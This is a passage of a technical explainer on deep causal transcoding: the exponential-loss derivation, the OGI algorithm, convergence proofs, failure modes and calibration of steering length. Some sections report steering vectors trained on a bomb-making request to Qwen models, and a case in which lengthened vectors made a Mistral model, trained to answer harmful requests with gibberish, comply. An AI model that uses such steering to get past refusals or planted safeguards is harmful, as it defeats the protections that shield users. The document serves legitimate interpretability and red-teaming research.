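$$\mathcal L = C - 2\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \cdot \Delta_R(v_\ell) + \sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'}\,(u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})\big(e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1\big),$$

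where $C$ depends only on the slice. Minimising $\mathcal L$ is the same as maximising

$$\underbrace{\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \cdot \Delta_R(v_\ell)}_{\text{causal importance}} \;-\; \frac12 \underbrace{\sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'}\,(u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})\big(e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1\big)}_{\text{similarity penalty}} .$$

The labels come from Mack. Causal importance measures how far a push of length $R$ along each input direction moves the target layer along the matching output direction. A single forward pass through the slice computes this for one factor, including the contributions of derivatives of every order. A direction that no layer responds to still has a causal importance of $R$ per unit of strength, because $\Delta(\theta) = \theta$ there.

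The similarity penalty discourages pairs of factors that resemble each other in both their input and output directions. If two factors have strength 1 and their input and output directions each have a dot product of 0.5, they contribute $0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.32$ for each ordering of the pair. If the input directions have a dot product of $-0.5$ instead, the contribution is $0.5 \times (-0.39) = -0.20$, a small bonus. The quadratic DCT has a similar penalty but squares the dot product of the input directions, so it gives 0.125 in both cases and, unlike the exponential DCT, cannot distinguish $v$ from $-v$.

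The exponential is useful mainly because it collapses the sum in this way; there is no evidence that the gates in a transformer are exponential. With another activation function $\sigma$, the order-$k$ part of the causal importance would be multiplied by $\sigma^{(k)}(0)$, and the sum would no longer equal the slice's output at one point. For $\sigma(x) = x^2$, only the second-order term is nonzero, which is why the quadratic DCT needs second derivatives.

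The toy slice with two exponential circuits shows how the higher orders help. With $c = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, the loss before any fitting is $C = 2(e - 1) = 3.44$. The true factors reduce it to zero, while the singular vectors of the Jacobian leave 0.91 even with the best possible strengths. Both pairs of directions fit the Jacobian equally well, so the whole difference comes from the higher derivatives.

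### The strengths in the printed formula

Unlike the objective above, the one printed in *Deep Causal Transcoding* omits $\alpha_\ell$ from the causal importance and leaves the terms with $\ell = \ell'$ out of the penalty. Taken literally, that version has no maximum. Two factors with overlapping input directions and opposed output directions have a negative penalty, so increasing their strengths raises the objective without limit. The full objective can't grow without limit, because $\mathcal L$ is a sum of squares and so is never negative.

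The omissions don't harm the algorithm. OGI uses only the gradient of the causal importance with respect to the directions. In this gradient, $\alpha_\ell$ multiplies factor $\ell$'s gradient by a positive number, which rescaling removes. The formula Mack uses to solve for the strengths at the end does include the terms with $\ell = \ell'$.

### When the Taylor series converges

The derivation holds only if the Taylor series converges at distance $R$, as Mack's theorem assumes. This condition fails in the earlier example of a neuron with activation $x \cdot s(x)$ and an input of $-5$, where $s(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The activation's nearest singularities are at $\pm \pi i$, a distance of $\sqrt{25 + \pi^2} \approx 5.9$ from $-5$, so the Taylor series there converges only for pushes that change the input by less than about 5.9. The push in the example changed it by 10.

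The loss is infinite for a slice that contains such neurons. If the series has a finite radius of convergence $\rho$, the $k$-th derivatives grow roughly like $k!/\rho^k$. The terms of $C$ then grow like $k!\,(R/\rho)^{2k}$, so $C$ diverges for every $R > 0$. This doesn't affect the choice of directions, because $C$ is the same for every fit and cancels when fits are compared.

Beyond the radius of convergence, maximising the objective is no longer equivalent to matching derivatives. But $u \cdot \Delta_R(v)$ is still the measured effect of a push of length $R$, and it is reasonable to look for pushes with large effects even without the theorem, as Mack's 2024 predecessor to DCTs did.

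### The algorithm, line by line

Let $J(\theta)$ be the slice's Jacobian when the intervention $\theta$ is already in place. The causal importance of one factor, $u \cdot \Delta_R(v)$, has two gradients:

$$\nabla_u = \Delta_R(v), \qquad \nabla_v = R\, J(Rv)^\top u .$$

OGI runs as follows:

1. Start with the approximate singular vectors of the Jacobian, from the 32-row random projection.
2. Make the input directions perpendicular by a QR decomposition. This writes the matrix of input directions as $V = QS$, where $Q$ has perpendicular unit columns and $S$ is upper triangular, and replaces $V$ with $Q$.
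3. For every factor, compute $\Delta_R(v_\ell)$ with a forward pass and $J(Rv_\ell)^\top u_\ell$ with a backward pass.
4. Replace $u_\ell$ with the first result and $v_\ell$ with the second.
5. Rescale all the directions to unit length.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times, or until the directions stop changing.
7. Solve for the strengths, $\alpha = K^{-1} b$, where $K_{\ell\ell'} = (u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})(e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1)$ and $b_\ell = u_\ell \cdot \Delta_R(v_\ell)$.

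The last step comes from setting the derivative of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $\alpha$ to zero. The forum version of the post describes it as minimising the error in the Hessian, but the formula is correct for the exponential loss. The earlier rounds don't use the strengths.

Implementations of step 2 need to correct the signs of the columns of $Q$. The QR decomposition doesn't determine these signs, and common software returns some columns reversed. In OGI, a reversed input direction would make the next forward pass add $-Rv$ instead of $Rv$, which can have a completely different effect, although the reversal is harmless in an SVD or a decomposition of the Hessian. Flipping every column whose diagonal entry in $S$ is negative fixes the problem.

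Both earlier algorithms are special cases of this one. If $R$ is tiny, the slice is almost linear, so $\Delta_R(v) \approx RJv$ and $J(Rv) \approx J$. Steps 3 and 4 then replace $u$ with $Jv$ and $v$ with $J^\top u$, and OGI becomes a version of block power iteration on the Jacobian. If the slice were purely quadratic, the two gradients would be proportional to $T(\cdot, v, v)$ and $T(u, v, \cdot)$, which are the two products used in orthogonalised ALS. A real slice contains derivatives of all orders, and $R$ determines how much each contributes.

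Mack developed OGI by adapting the symmetric Hessian algorithm to the new objective. No theorem guarantees that it recovers the true factors, even when $\varepsilon$ is zero, though he links to a preliminary demonstration on synthetic data.

### A run on the toy slice

For the toy slice, the two circuits' output directions are perpendicular, so the update in step 4 has a simple form:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; e^{R\,v_1 \cdot v}\,(u \cdot u_1)\, v_1 + e^{R\,v_2 \cdot v}\,(u \cdot u_2)\, v_2 .$$

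Both the exponential and the dot product with $u$ favour whichever feature is already ahead.

With $c = 0.1$ and $R = 3$, the first estimate starts 35 degrees from $v_1$, as in the Hessian example. Its angle to $v_1$ falls to 24.6, 9.4, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 degrees over five rounds, then settles at 0.07. The Hessian algorithm took about as many rounds on the same problem.

With $R = 0.1$ and the same starting point, the estimate instead drifts towards the leading singular vector, which is 42 degrees from both features. After ten rounds it is about 38 degrees from $v_1$ and still drifting. OGI can separate overlapping features only if the push is long enough for the slice's curvature to matter. A later section explains how Mack chooses that length.

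Mack's listing computes both gradients before updating either direction, so each new input direction depends on the output direction from the previous round. Updating the output direction $u$ first and starting the backward pass from the new $u$ would take no extra computation. In the toy slice, this order converges to the same directions faster, with angles of 18.4, 1.7 and 0.1 degrees after three rounds. The difference is larger near the linear limit, because the listing's order needs two rounds to apply $J^\top J$ once.

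### Why the step has no size

Ordinary gradient ascent adds a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient to the current estimate. On the unit sphere the update would be

$$v \leftarrow \frac{v + \eta \nabla_v}{\|v + \eta \nabla_v\|} .$$

As $\eta$ grows, the old $v$ contributes less to the new direction, which in the limit is the rescaled gradient. This is step 4 followed by step 5, so Mack describes OGI as gradient ascent with an infinite step size.

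Replacing the current estimate $v$ entirely with the rescaled gradient makes sense on a sphere. At a maximum, the gradient must be parallel or antiparallel to $v$, because any sideways component would mean that turning $v$ slightly could still raise the objective. The update therefore leaves a maximum unchanged, provided the gradient points along $v$ and not along $-v$. The next section covers whether the iteration approaches such a point from nearby.

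Mack reports that in the literature on tensors, methods with large steps, such as alternating least squares and the tensor power method, generally perform better and tolerate noise better than plain gradient descent. They also leave the user with one less setting to tune.

### Orthogonal at the start of a round only

OGI leaves out the similarity penalty when it updates the directions. Without the penalty, each factor's causal importance depends only on its own pair of directions, so the 512 searches would run independently and many would probably end at the same few strong directions. The QR step keeps the searches apart. The update that follows can then bring the directions closer together again, as in orthogonalised ALS.

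The QR step is less selective than the penalty it replaces. The penalty is zero for two factors with perpendicular output directions, however similar their input directions are. The QR step still separates their input directions, and the gradient has to bring them back together in every round. The QR step also limits the number of factors to the width of the model, which the penalty does not.

A QR decomposition also treats the directions unequally, since it leaves the first unchanged but can move later ones a long way. An SVD can instead find the perpendicular set closest to the current estimates as a whole. Mack credits Jordan Taylor with telling him that physicists have used SVDs to orthogonalise tensor networks since at least 2009. QR gave better results in Mack's early experiments, though he judged them by reading and reports no figures.

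A possible reason is that treating the estimates unequally separates those that have landed on the same feature. Suppose two estimates both lie almost exactly on the feature $v_1$. The QR step keeps the first there and sends the second to a perpendicular direction, where it can converge to another feature. The SVD moves both about 45 degrees away from $v_1$, on opposite sides, so each still has a large component along $v_1$ that may pull it back.

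### The method it replaced

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (April 2024), Mack learned each vector separately. He fixed its length at $R$ and used AMSGrad, a standard optimiser that adapts its own step sizes, to maximise the change at the target layer. Different random starts could lead to different vectors. He could also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which he found helped him get varied vectors efficiently, especially on larger models.

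Few of the trained vectors were worth keeping. On Qwen-14B-Chat, Mack trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions. Most only made the model reword its refusal, and he discussed four as interesting. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication from a week-long project, trained 128 vectors on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found several that corresponded to real features. With so few useful vectors in a batch, the computation needed for each one matters a great deal.

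In its simplest form, the 2024 objective is the $m = 1$ case of the exponential loss. With one factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = C - 2\alpha\, u \cdot \Delta_R(v) + \alpha^2 (e - 1).$$

The best $u$ points along $\Delta_R(v)$, and the best strength is $\|\Delta_R(v)\|/(e - 1)$. Substituting both leaves

$$\mathcal L = C - \frac{\|\Delta_R(v)\|^2}{e - 1},$$

so minimising the loss means maximising $\|\Delta_R(v)\|^2$, the squared length of the change. This gives the older method a justification it originally lacked. Mack had argued that a direction with unusually large effects must matter to the network. The derivation adds that, within the radius of convergence, the direction found is also the best single factor for explaining the slice's derivatives.

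However, the 2024 objective measured the change at each token position before adding up the results, whereas $\Delta$ averages the changes first. Suppose one vector causes a change of length 50 at only one of 50 positions, and another causes a change of length 1 in the same direction at every position. The average change has length 1 in both cases. The sum of squared lengths is 2,500 for the first vector and 50 for the second, so the older objective scores concentrated changes much higher. It also had an exponent that could increase this difference. Someone looking for a behaviour that depends on one or two tokens might want that option back.

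#### Tensor power iteration

Mack compares the one-at-a-time search to tensor power iteration, which Anandkumar and colleagues studied in 2014. Tensor power iteration repeats the tensor power update from the previous section until it converges to one factor $a$ with weight $w$. It then subtracts $w\, a \otimes a \otimes a$ from the tensor and starts again on the remainder. This subtraction, called deflation, removes the factor already found without restricting where the next search can go.

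A perpendicularity constraint is much stricter, as the toy slice with $c = 0.5$ and $R = 3$ shows. The vector with the largest local effect near $v_1$ is 2.6 degrees from $v_1$. The next vector must be perpendicular to that one, so it can get no closer to $v_2$ than about 33 degrees. Pushing along this closest vector gives a response of 11.5 in the French direction, compared with 19.1 for $v_2$. Exact deflation would remove the first circuit, and the second search would then find $v_2$.

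OGI also evaluates its second factor at a perpendicular direction in each round, but then replaces that direction with the gradient. The gradient there points almost entirely along $v_2$, so the second estimate ends less than a tenth of a degree from $v_2$. The first estimate ends 2.6 degrees from $v_1$, as before.

#### Derivatives at zero, tried early

In a comment on the April post, Mack wrote that he had also tried a shortcut, computing the first few eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian at $\theta = 0$ using the bomb-making prompt on Qwen-1.8B. Steering with these vectors did nothing interesting, whatever length he scaled them to, and he concluded that full gradient descent was necessary.

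That experiment tested only first-derivative information. With the settings Mack used, the objective is a sum of squared changes that are all zero at $\theta = 0$, so its Hessian there is $2J^\top J$, where $J$ stacks the Jacobians for all token positions. The eigenvectors of this Hessian are the right singular vectors of $J$. In the same comment, Mack said he had not tried the singular vectors of the Jacobian, apparently without noticing that they were the eigenvectors he had tested. Ayyub and Strand later got useful steering from vectors of this kind on newer models, so the failure may have had more to do with the model or the layers than with the method.

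### What a run costs

Each factor takes one forward and one backward pass per round. For 512 factors and ten rounds, this takes $10 \times 512 = 5{,}120$ backward passes, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian of a model of width 4,096. Each pass runs the slice on all the training prompts, so eight prompts take about eight times as much computation as one prompt of the same length.

Computing the full Jacobian takes more passes as the model gets wider, whereas OGI's number of passes depends only on the number of factors and rounds. With 512 factors, OGI takes as many passes as the full Jacobian at a width of 5,120, the width of Qwen3-14B, and fewer in wider models.

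The table compares the methods discussed so far on a model of width 4,096. It leaves out forward passes and assumes the April 2024 method learns its vectors strictly one after another.

| Method | Directions | Backward passes | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of the projected Jacobian | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| SVD of the full Jacobian | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |
| *Power Steering*, one pair of layers | 12 | 180 | 5 |
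| Quadratic DCT | 512 | 10,240 second-derivative products | 10 |
| Exponential DCT with OGI | 512 | 5,120 | 10 |
| April 2024 method | 512 | 51,200 to 512,000 | 51,200 to 512,000 |

The last row follows from Mack's statement that the older method needed between 100 and 1,000 optimiser steps for each vector. OGI does 10 to 100 times less computation in total, but the reduction in running time can be much larger because the 512 factors don't depend on one another within a round, so a GPU can process many of them together. When the older method constrains its vectors to be perpendicular, it has to finish one before starting the next.

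OGI also takes fewer backward passes per direction than the linear method in *Power Steering*, ten compared with 15. The linear method saves computation mainly by computing fewer directions per pair of layers, whereas OGI computes many for a single pair.

Mack reports that learning 512 vectors from one prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 30 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. This is consistent with a rough count of operations. Ten of the model's 32 layers hold about 2 billion weights, and each weight takes about two operations per token in a forward pass and two more in a backward pass. With a 25-token prompt, 5,120 passes in each direction take about $10^{15}$ operations, which the chip could do in roughly a second at its peak 16-bit throughput. Small batches and the memory needed for automatic differentiation probably account for much of the difference between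 this and the reported time.

The other steps add little computation. Initialisation takes 32 backward passes and one forward-mode pass per factor. A QR decomposition of a $4{,}096 \times 512$ matrix takes about 4 billion operations, less than a twentieth of one backward pass in the example above. Finding the strengths requires running one more forward pass per factor and solving 512 linear equations.

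## Checking convergence, and how the iteration goes wrong

Mack stops OGI after about ten rounds, or earlier if the directions stop changing. A run's success is harder to judge than in ordinary training, because OGI has no loss that must fall from one round to the next. Each update leaves out the similarity penalty, and the QR step that follows can undo some of the update's gain in causal importance.

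### What to watch

Causal importance is the easiest quantity to track. For a factor with the best possible output direction, it equals the length of $\Delta_R(v)$, which every round already computes. A direction that passes through the slice unchanged has a causal importance of exactly $R$, so if the value for an estimated direction stays near $R$, that direction probably doesn't match anything the layers use.

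The second check is how far each direction moves from the end of one round, after the gradient update, to the end of the next. The QR step moves overlapping directions every round, even in a converged run, so comparing directions before and after that step would make the run look as if it hadn't converged.

One can also repeat the run with a different random projection, which gives different starting directions, and look for each learned direction's closest match in the other run, counting only matches with the same sign. Among 512 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given vector typically has a dot product of only about 0.05, so a dot product of 0.9 is not luck.

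Ten rounds is consistent with Sharan and Valiant's experiments using orthogonalised ALS on tensors, in which all $k$ factors converged within about $\log k$ rounds. For 512 factors, that is about 6 rounds with natural logarithms or 9 with base 2.

### Why more factors give a smoother curve

In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack plots causal importance against the number of rounds for 8, 64 and 512 factors, all trained on the bomb-making prompt. The curve for 8 factors is unstable, the one for 64 is smoother, and the one for 512 is smooth and levels off quickly. He concludes that OGI typically converges in ten rounds with enough factors.

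The extra factors cannot stabilise the others. A QR decomposition processes the columns in order, and each new column depends only on itself and the ones before it. The gradient for a factor depends only on its own pair of directions. The first 8 directions in a run with 512 factors therefore follow exactly the same path as they would in a run with 8, if both runs start from the same directions.

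The smoothness must then come from adding up more curves. If the factors fluctuate independently, the total for 512 factors fluctuates 8 times less, relative to its size, than the total for 8. Many of the later factors may also lie on directions that have little effect on the layers' outputs, where causal importance stays close to $R$ and can't fluctuate much. We can therefore learn little about any particular direction from a smooth total, so it is safer to plot the factors separately. If the code doesn't correct the QR sign reversals described in the previous section, they may also cause sudden jumps in a single factor.

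### What is proved for perpendicular features

The previous section left open whether the iteration approaches a maximum from nearby. For perpendicular features there is a good answer. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2018), in *Eigenvectors of Orthogonally Decomposable Functions*, study functions of the form

$$F(v) = \sum_i g_i(e_i \cdot v),$$

where the $e_i$ are unknown perpendicular unit vectors and each $g_i$ is a function of one variable. They analyse gradient iteration, which repeatedly replaces $v$ with $\nabla F(v)$ rescaled to unit length.

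A single OGI estimate fits this description if each round updates $u$ first and then uses the new $u$ to update $v$. The combined step replaces $v$ with $J(Rv)^\top \Delta_R(v)$, which is proportional to the gradient of $F(v) = \tfrac12\|\Delta_R(v)\|^2$. If the slice is a sum of circuits $f_\ell(v_\ell \cdot v)\,u_\ell$ with perpendicular output directions, then

$$F(v) = \tfrac12 \sum_\ell f_\ell(v_\ell \cdot v)^2 ,$$

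and when the input directions are perpendicular too, this is exactly the kind of function in the theorems.

The theorems require each $g_i$ to be even or odd, and $|g_i(\sqrt{x})|$ to be strictly convex with zero slope at $x = 0$. Roughly, $g_i$ must grow faster than a square. Under these conditions, Belkin and colleagues prove that the local maxima of $|F|$ on the sphere are exactly the vectors $\pm e_i$. There are exponentially many other stationary points, such as equal mixtures of two hidden directions, but all are unstable. From almost every starting point, the iteration converges to a hidden direction, up to sign.

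The iteration also converges faster than power iteration on a matrix, which multiplies each component by a fixed number. Here the multiplier grows with the component, so the largest component grows relative to the others, and an estimate that starts close enough to any hidden direction converges to it. For quadratic gates, $g(x)$ is proportional to $x^4$ and convergence is of order 3, so the number of correct digits roughly triples each round. The Hessian iteration on perpendicular features is this case.

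Exponential gates violate two of the conditions because $(e^{Rx} - 1)^2$ is neither even nor odd and behaves like a square for small $x$. In the toy slice with $c = 0$, this slows convergence near a feature, so the unwanted component shrinks by only a constant factor each round. At $R = 3$ that factor is about 128, which is fast enough, but at $R = 0.1$ the component shrinks by only 14% per round.

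#### Errors in the gradient

Belkin and colleagues also allow a small error in the gradient. If the norm of this error never exceeds some small $\eta$, a modified algorithm recovers every hidden direction with an error of at most a constant times $\eta/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly convex the functions $|g_i(\sqrt x)|$ are. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension and the other relevant quantities. The modified algorithm occasionally moves the estimate a short random distance so that it can escape unstable stationary points. The guarantee assumes no particular structure in the gradient error and nothing about second derivatives. This makes it attractive for a slice, where the error would come from the multi-step remainder $\varepsilon(\theta)$ and its Jacobian.

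The theory assumes perpendicular features, though, and no comparable theorem is known for OGI on overlapping ones. A standard way around this is whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes the hidden directions perpendicular. Sharan and Valiant describe whitening as ill-conditioned in high dimensions and as the step that takes the most computation in the algorithms that use it. Whitening also can't help when there are more features than dimensions, because no change of coordinates can make them all perpendicular.

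### When two overlapping features merge

The toy slice with two equally strong circuits is simple enough to analyse fully. Neither Mack nor Belkin and colleagues work through this case, so the following calculation is not a published result.

With $u$ updated first, a single estimate changes according to

$$v \;\leftarrow\; w(v_1 \cdot v)\,v_1 + w(v_2 \cdot v)\,v_2 ,$$

followed by rescaling. The weight function $w(x)$ is $x$ for power iteration on the Jacobian, $x^3$ for the Hessian iteration, and $e^{Rx}(e^{Rx} - 1)$ for OGI. By symmetry, the merged direction $v_1 + v_2$ is a fixed point in all three cases. The outcome depends on whether it attracts nearby estimates or repels them.

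Take an estimate slightly off the merged direction, $v_1 + (1 + \delta)v_2$. The ratio of its dot products with the two features is

$$\frac{v_2 \cdot v}{v_1 \cdot v} = \frac{c + 1 + \delta}{1 + c(1 + \delta)} \approx 1 + \frac{1 - c}{1 + c}\,\delta .$$

The overlap therefore shrinks the imbalance by a factor of $(1-c)/(1+c)$. The weight function then enlarges it again. Let $\kappa$ be the percentage by which $w$ rises when its argument rises by 1%. After one round the imbalance is $\kappa\frac{1-c}{1+c}\,\delta$, so the merged direction repels when

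$$\kappa > \frac{1 + c}{1 - c} .$$

For perpendicular features, this requirement reduces to $\kappa > 1$, which is another form of Belkin and colleagues' convexity condition. The requirement is stricter when features overlap.

Power iteration has $\kappa = 1$, so for any positive $c$ it is drawn to the merged direction, which is the leading singular vector. The Hessian iteration has $\kappa = 3$, so the merged direction repels as long as $c$ is below $1/2$. The estimate then settles at $v_1 + s^3 v_2$, or its mirror image near $v_2$, where

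$$s = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4c^2}}{2c} .$$

At $c = 0.3$ this gives $s = 1/3$, so the estimate ends at $v_1 + v_2/27$, about 2 degrees from $v_1$. As $c$ approaches $1/2$, $s$ approaches 1 and the two separate answers approach each other, and above $c = 1/2$ they no longer exist.

For OGI, $\kappa$ depends on the scale. Write $z = R\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ for $R$ times the dot product of the merged direction with either feature. Then the merged direction repels when

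$$\frac{z\,(2e^z - 1)}{e^z - 1} > \frac{1 + c}{1 - c} .$$

The left side is close to 1 for tiny $z$, as in power iteration, and grows roughly like $2z$, so a large enough $R$ can separate the features at any overlap below 1. Updating $u$ and $v$ simultaneously, as in Mack's listing, changes the speed but not this condition.

| $c$ | Angle between the features | First estimate in the Hessian iteration | OGI needs $R$ above about |
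|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.06° from $v_1$ | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 2.0° from $v_1$ | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 66° | 6.2° from $v_1$ | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 53° | Merged | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 37° | Merged | 4.7 |

The earlier run with $c = 0.1$ and $R = 0.1$ drifted towards the leading singular vector because its push was half the required length, as the first row shows. A run that passes the threshold can still give an inexact answer. With $c = 0.6$ and $R = 3$, the first estimate settles 5.7 degrees from $v_1$, and the second ends about 0.1 degrees from $v_2$.

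These values of $R$ apply only to the toy slice, whose gates grow by a factor of $e$ for each unit of push. A real model's gates bend at some other scale, but the pattern probably still holds.

Unequal strengths make merging less likely. If the first circuit is twice as strong as the second, the Hessian iteration separates the two at $c = 0.6$. Even from a start at $v_1 + v_2$, the first estimate ends within 3 degrees of $v_1$ and the second almost exactly at $v_2$. Merging is therefore mainly a danger for features that overlap heavily and have similar strengths. Near-synonymous features, if a model has them, seem the most likely to merge.

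### A wrong answer that passes every check

At $c = 0.6$ with equal strengths, simultaneous diagonalisation recovered both features exactly from the Hessian. The Hessian iteration's first estimate instead goes to $v_1 + v_2$, and the QR step makes the second estimate perpendicular to it, which gives $v_1 - v_2$. These are the singular vectors of the Jacobian, so in this case the iteration finds nothing that the first derivatives alone would not give.

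If the run also starts from those singular vectors, the directions don't change and the causal-importance curve is flat from the first round. Other starting points in the same plane lead to the same pair of directions, so agreement across starts also looks excellent.

When the iteration starts at the correct answer, the first estimate moves 8.7 degrees away from $v_1$ in the first round and 25 degrees within ten. Its causal importance rises from 1.06 to 1.13 as it merges, but the second estimate loses far more, so the total for the pair falls from 2.13 to 1.41. A total that falls over several rounds is therefore worth investigating.

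An estimate can move very little between rounds without having converged, even when the merged direction repels it. At $c = 0.3$, an estimate that starts 0.1 degrees from the merged direction moves less than half a degree in each of the first five rounds, and after ten rounds it has covered only about 11 of the 34 degrees to its destination. Moving the final directions slightly at random and running a few more rounds would reveal the false convergence, because an unstable fixed point doesn't pull the estimate back. The random jumps in Belkin and colleagues' algorithm serve the same purpose.

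Detecting a stable but merged direction requires a different test, such as comparing how well two runs fit. With the best strengths, the loss equals a constant minus $b^\top \alpha$, so of two runs at the same $R$, the one with the larger $b^\top\alpha$ fits better. In the toy Hessian at $c = 0.6$, $b^\top\alpha$ is 1.36 for the merged pair and 2 for the true factors. For OGI, another test is to continue the run at a larger $R$ and see whether one direction splits into two.

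The merged pair isn't a local minimum of the squared error in the Hessian, since slightly turning the second estimate reduces the error. Ordinary ALS never increases that error, so it would not return to the merged pair after a small random change. This supports Sharan and Valiant's advice to finish with ordinary ALS when factors overlap heavily. OGI has no finishing stage, but one could add a few ordinary gradient steps on the full objective, including the similarity penalty.

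### Other ways to orthogonalise

Mack attributes the instability he saw when he made the output estimates perpendicular too to shared output directions. Suppose two circuits write to the same output direction $u_0$. Making the output estimates perpendicular leaves the second estimate with no component along $u_0$, so its gradient $J(Rv)^\top u$ contains nothing from either circuit. In a real slice the gradient would not be exactly zero, but rescaling would bring the small remainder up to unit length. The input direction could then end up somewhere unrelated in every round.

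In a reply to a comment on *Deep Causal Transcoding*, however, Mack describes the evidence for shared output directions as mixed. In the one run he measured, the output directions of the top-scoring factors were on average less similar to one another than their input directions were. He says a proper comparison would need several runs. The learned output directions may also differ from the true ones, so the measurement doesn't establish whether circuits share outputs.

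His preference for QR over SVD orthogonalisation is harder to explain with the toy slice, where the SVD does better. At $c = 0.6$, QR merges the two estimates. The SVD places them 45 degrees on either side of the direction halfway between them, and one round of the Hessian iteration then takes them to $v_1 + v_2/27$ and $v_2 + v_1/27$, each 1.7 degrees from a true feature, where they stay.

QR is better than the SVD at separating estimates that have landed on the same feature (see the previous section). It is the better choice overall if such duplicates are a more common problem in real slices than pairs of equally strong, heavily overlapping features. A run could also use QR for the early rounds, to spread the estimates out, and the SVD for the last few.

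### Tensors with no best fit

Some failures come from the fitting problem rather than the algorithm. For a matrix, the SVD always gives a best approximation with any chosen number of factors. *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* (De Silva and Lim, 2008) shows that a tensor with three or more indices may have no such approximation, whichever norm measures the error. This can happen for any number of factors from 2 up to the smallest dimension of the tensor. These tensors have positive volume, so a randomly drawn tensor has a non-zero chance of being one.

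A small example shows how a best fit can fail to exist. Suppose the second-order response of a slice to a push $(x, y)$ is $(2xy,\; x^2)$. Two quadratic factors can come close to it:

$$n\left(x + \tfrac{y}{n}\right)^2 \left(1, \tfrac1n\right) - n\,x^2\,(1, 0) = \left(2xy + \tfrac{y^2}{n},\;\; x^2 + \tfrac{2xy}{n} + \tfrac{y^2}{n^2}\right).$$

At $n = 100$ every coefficient is within 0.02 of its target, and at $n = 1{,}000$ within 0.002. This tensor needs three factors, so the error with two never reaches zero, and for every pair of factors there is a better pair. As $n$ grows, the two input directions become nearly identical, the output directions become nearly opposite, and both strengths grow without limit. We would learn almost nothing about the slice by steering with either input direction, because the fit depends on a tiny difference between two huge terms.

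An algorithm that steadily reduces the fitting error can follow such a sequence indefinitely. Mack's two iterative algorithms are less prone to this because they compute each output direction from its input direction, so two nearly identical input directions with a clear response get nearly identical output directions, not opposite ones. The final solve for the strengths can still become unstable when two factors almost coincide, because $K$ is then nearly singular. Strengths far larger than the measured responses are a sign of this instability, and the ranking of factors by strength then means little.

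## Setting the size of the intervention

The scale $R$ sets the weight of the higher derivatives relative to the Jacobian when training an exponential DCT. It is also the length of the vector added during steering. For linear and quadratic DCTs, $R$ is used only in steering.

If the training value is too small, overlapping features merge, as they did in the toy slice. If it is too large, the fit depends mainly on high-order derivatives, which Mack expects to be noisy. In steering, a vector that is too short does nothing, and one that is too long makes the model write nonsense.

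Mack proposes using the same value for both. He draws on theories of computation in superposition, which hold that a network takes a dot product with some direction and then applies a nonlinear gate to filter out interference from other features. If these theories are right, a push starts to have meaningful effects at the length where gates respond nonlinearly. Training needs the same nonlinearity to tell overlapping features apart. The argument also requires all the important gates to become nonlinear at roughly the same length, which Mack assumes without testing.

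### The calibration procedure

Mack's procedure looks for the length at which the slice stops being approximately linear:

1. Draw $n$ random unit vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at the source layer.
2. Compute the linear response $J r_i$ to each, using forward-mode differentiation.
3. For a trial value of $R$, run the slice with each $R r_i$ added and sum the squared gaps between the true change and the linear prediction:

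$$E(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \Delta(R r_i) - R J r_i \big\|^2$$

4. Adjust $R$ with a root-finding routine until $E(R) = \lambda$.

This replaces the setting $R$ with another, $\lambda$, so it helps only if a single $\lambda$ works for many models. Mack used $\lambda = 0.5$ for every exponential DCT he trained, always with a ten-layer slice. He reports that this value worked across several models of about 7 billion parameters and on the 64-layer Qwen model. He calls the procedure preliminary and expects later work to refine or replace it.

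A slice with a single exponential unit, pushed straight along its input direction, shows how quickly the gap grows:

| $R$ | True response, $e^R - 1$ | Linear prediction | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 2 | 4.39 | 19.3 |

The squared gap reaches 0.5 at $R \approx 0.99$. At that length the nonlinear part of the response is about 70% as large as the linear part.

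### Absolute or relative error

The formula for $E(R)$ sums over all the random directions without dividing by anything, so, taken literally, it makes the calibrated $R$ depend on choices unrelated to the model's features. For moderate pushes the gap is mostly second-order, so it grows like $R^2$ and its square like $R^4$. Using 128 random directions instead of 8 makes $E$ about 16 times larger, which halves the calibrated $R$.

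The scale of the residual stream also matters. Suppose two models do the same computation, but every residual vector in the second is 100 times longer. Steering the second model should take vectors 100 times longer, but with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the calibrated $R$ would be only 10 times larger.

Dividing $E(R)$ by the summed squares of the linear predictions, $\sum_i \|R J r_i\|^2$, fixes both problems. This barely changes the answer for the single exponential unit, which is still about 0.99, but it would matter a great deal between models. That 0.5 worked on several models suggests Mack's code may include a similar division. Anyone reusing that value should check the code first, because 0.5 means something different with and without the division.

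### A model where the value was far too small

The procedure failed on the Mistral-7B-Instruct model trained to answer harmful requests with gibberish. With layer 5 as the source and eight harmful instructions as prompts, calibration gave $R = 0.21$. Mack found that vectors of this length had no meaningful effect on the model's answers. He kept the directions trained at 0.21 but steered with vectors four times as long, at $R = 0.84$, and the best of these made the model comply.

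This is a large error. If the gap is mostly second-order, $\lambda$ would have to be $4^4 = 256$ times larger to reach 0.84 with the absolute error, or 16 times larger with the relative one. This result also undermines the argument for using the same length for training and steering, since here the length that gave useful directions in training was useless for steering.

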